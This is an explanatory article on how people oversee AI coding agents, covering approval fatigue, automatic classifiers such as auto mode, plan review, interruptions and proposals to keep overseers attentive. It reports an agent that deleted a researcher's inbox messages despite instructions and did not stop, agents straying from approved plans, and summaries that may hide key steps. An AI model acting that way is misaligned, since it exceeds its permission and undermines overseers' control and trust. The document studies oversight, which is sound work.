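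- Review the result: the manager checks afterwards what is gone, which helps only if someone can restore it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, most of them at Microsoft. The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code and rarely watched an agent at work. They also set limits in advance, such as a list of files the agent must never delete.

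Finished code doesn't show everything an agent did to produce it. For example, the agent might have read a file of passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance, so developers who check the code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about the actions.

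Reviewing results also takes time, and 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. A summary is quicker to read, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise report on a long task can hide the decisive step.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

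Approval and rejection rates don't measure how often people catch mistakes. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Without an automatic check, many users would therefore have no check in practice.

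Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. One interviewee said careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of respondents had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain wider privileges, so some of the inattention may be a sensible way to save effort for the requests that matter.

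Even an attentive person can't judge an action when the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

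### The study of 1,053 testers

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a workspace set up for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a program called a classifier labels each action as safe or risky before it runs.

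The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have provided almost no extra protection.

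Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but some of it may occur because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The company was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers had no projects to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test workspace could do real harm. A developer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful. The published results also omit how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The gap is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse it, but the exact percentages may not apply to everyday work.

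Records of real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. An AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

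### Reviewing plans

A plan covers the whole task at once, so reviewing it is less tiring than answering a hundred prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the usual reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). A good plan could reveal either problem before the agent starts work.

But the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people supervising an older AI model on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Three of the AI's plans were correct and three were flawed. People who could edit the plans improved one flawed plan but worsened another, as well as all three correct ones. For each flawed plan, at most 21% of the people who could not edit doubted that it would work. Taking part in the planning also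 increased mental demand and frustration.

An agent may also depart from the plan it presented. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. An office manager who approves a plan to delete one folder still has to check that the agent left the others alone.

### Watching and interrupting

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

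Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight but have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. It therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise asks for the ability to intervene, without requiring approval of each step.)

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of oversight than it looks. Users who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt the agent to redirect it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace the refusals a new user would give at a prompt. Most of the common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may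 also have been attempting harder tasks. The Decoder article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summed up the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Long tasks probably get little attention while they run. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, the analytics firm Jellyfish Research looked at the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns in its data. In 83% of them, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time. This measure doesn't distinguish corrections from extra instructions, and someone who watches without typing would presumably count as inactive.

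Supervising an AI agent is hard even for people who try to pay attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites containing dark patterns, design tricks that steer users into choices they don't want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Some also missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the changing screen.

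Interrupting also depends on the agent stopping in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Agents can also stop on their own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

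### Automatic review by default

One response to approval fatigue is to stop asking people about every action. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

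Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions in a year and 50 of them are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's study, people reviewing every action would let about 43 of the dangerous ones through, and auto mode would let through five or six. If auto mode also wrongly blocked 1% of the safe actions, it would block about 545 actions in all, about one in 12 of them dangerous. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would have far fewer decisions to make and far more reason to think about each one.

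It isn't clear that people would think harder about them. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

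| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

When the model filtered first, most prompts concerned actions that went too far, but people blocked no more of these actions than they did without the filter. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so people may have had little fatigue for the filter to relieve. The model never blocked anything itself, so the experiment doesn't test a check like auto mode.

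The group with rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a traveller might welcome an offer to call the airport. Yan also assigned some of the last participants to this group directly rather than at random, which makes the comparison less reliable.

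These people stopped far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's prompts were few and described each action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the person hadn't asked for. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these explains the gap, but together they suggest that people can be more useful when prompts are few and easy to understand.

The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval, but he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads than about accidents. Anthropic claims to have largely dealt with such instructions, and he wants independent confirmation of this. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

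Limiting access works even when both the person and the check fail. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however tired its supervisor is. Anthropic says sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated part of the computer, is safe but takes a lot of upkeep because each new capability needs configuring. Many useful jobs also require access to something valuable. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent must be able to spend money.

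Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions. It reports that business users with auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't make the case for automatic review wrong. Some evidence also suggests that people could concentrate on the actions that matter most. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible. That would leave a person about eight in every 1,000 actions to review closely.

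### Designing the work so that overseers stay able

The other response is to change the overseer's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people pay less attention when they approve a stream of mostly safe actions, and lose the knowledge needed to notice an agent's mistakes when they leave the work to it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

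Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the AI. If a tired overseer approves a confidently worded summary without checking it, and the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the agent may learn to produce work that people approve quickly. This loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

Their proposals fall into six groups:

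- Add friction at important steps. The overseer might record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These are forms of cognitive forcing.
- Choose which decisions reach a person. Designers can set limits the agent may not cross without approval, group related actions into one review, and let software check whatever needs no judgement.
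- Monitor the reviewing. An organisation can track how long people take, how often they refuse and whether they ask for more information. It can also plant known errors, called canaries, and see who catches them.
- Train people. Overseers would regularly do the task without AI, learn what kinds of errors to expect and practise noticing when their own attention slips.
- Limit the workload, with compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long jobs.
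- Design the role well. Overseers should have the expertise to judge the work and should gain nothing from approving it. Their employer shouldn't reward them for volume.

Developers would build the first two into their products, while the organisations that use agents would be responsible for most of the rest.

Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research but did not test these proposals, and the evidence for them is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is a good reason to try breaks, but Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. The drop also happened within a single session, so it isn't evidence that overseers lose skill over months. Supervision does seem tiring. Although 83% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

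Training that only makes people aware of the risks may achieve less than its supporters hope. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. This supports giving people something concrete to review, although more careful people may be more likely to look at such comparisons.

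Canaries are more promising because a few are enough to identify very poor reviewing. Suppose an employer plants five errors and investigates anyone who catches at most one. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, like the average tester in Anthropic's study, would fail this test about 86% of the time. One who catches 80% would fail less than 1% of the time. The employer would still have to find out why a reviewer missed the errors.

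Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a request open for 30 seconds before approving it.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent requests permission to act and may have many steps under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The February data show that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, but don't show that they catch more mistakes.

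In practice, each of the two responses depends on the other. Ten seconds of enforced thought before each of 200 prompts would add 33 minutes to a day, so friction is practical only if something selects the few actions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks before human review. Automatic review leaves the hardest decisions to people who may have followed little of the agent's work that day. A developer asked to approve one change to a live database has to know what the database is for, what the agent has already altered and how to restore it.
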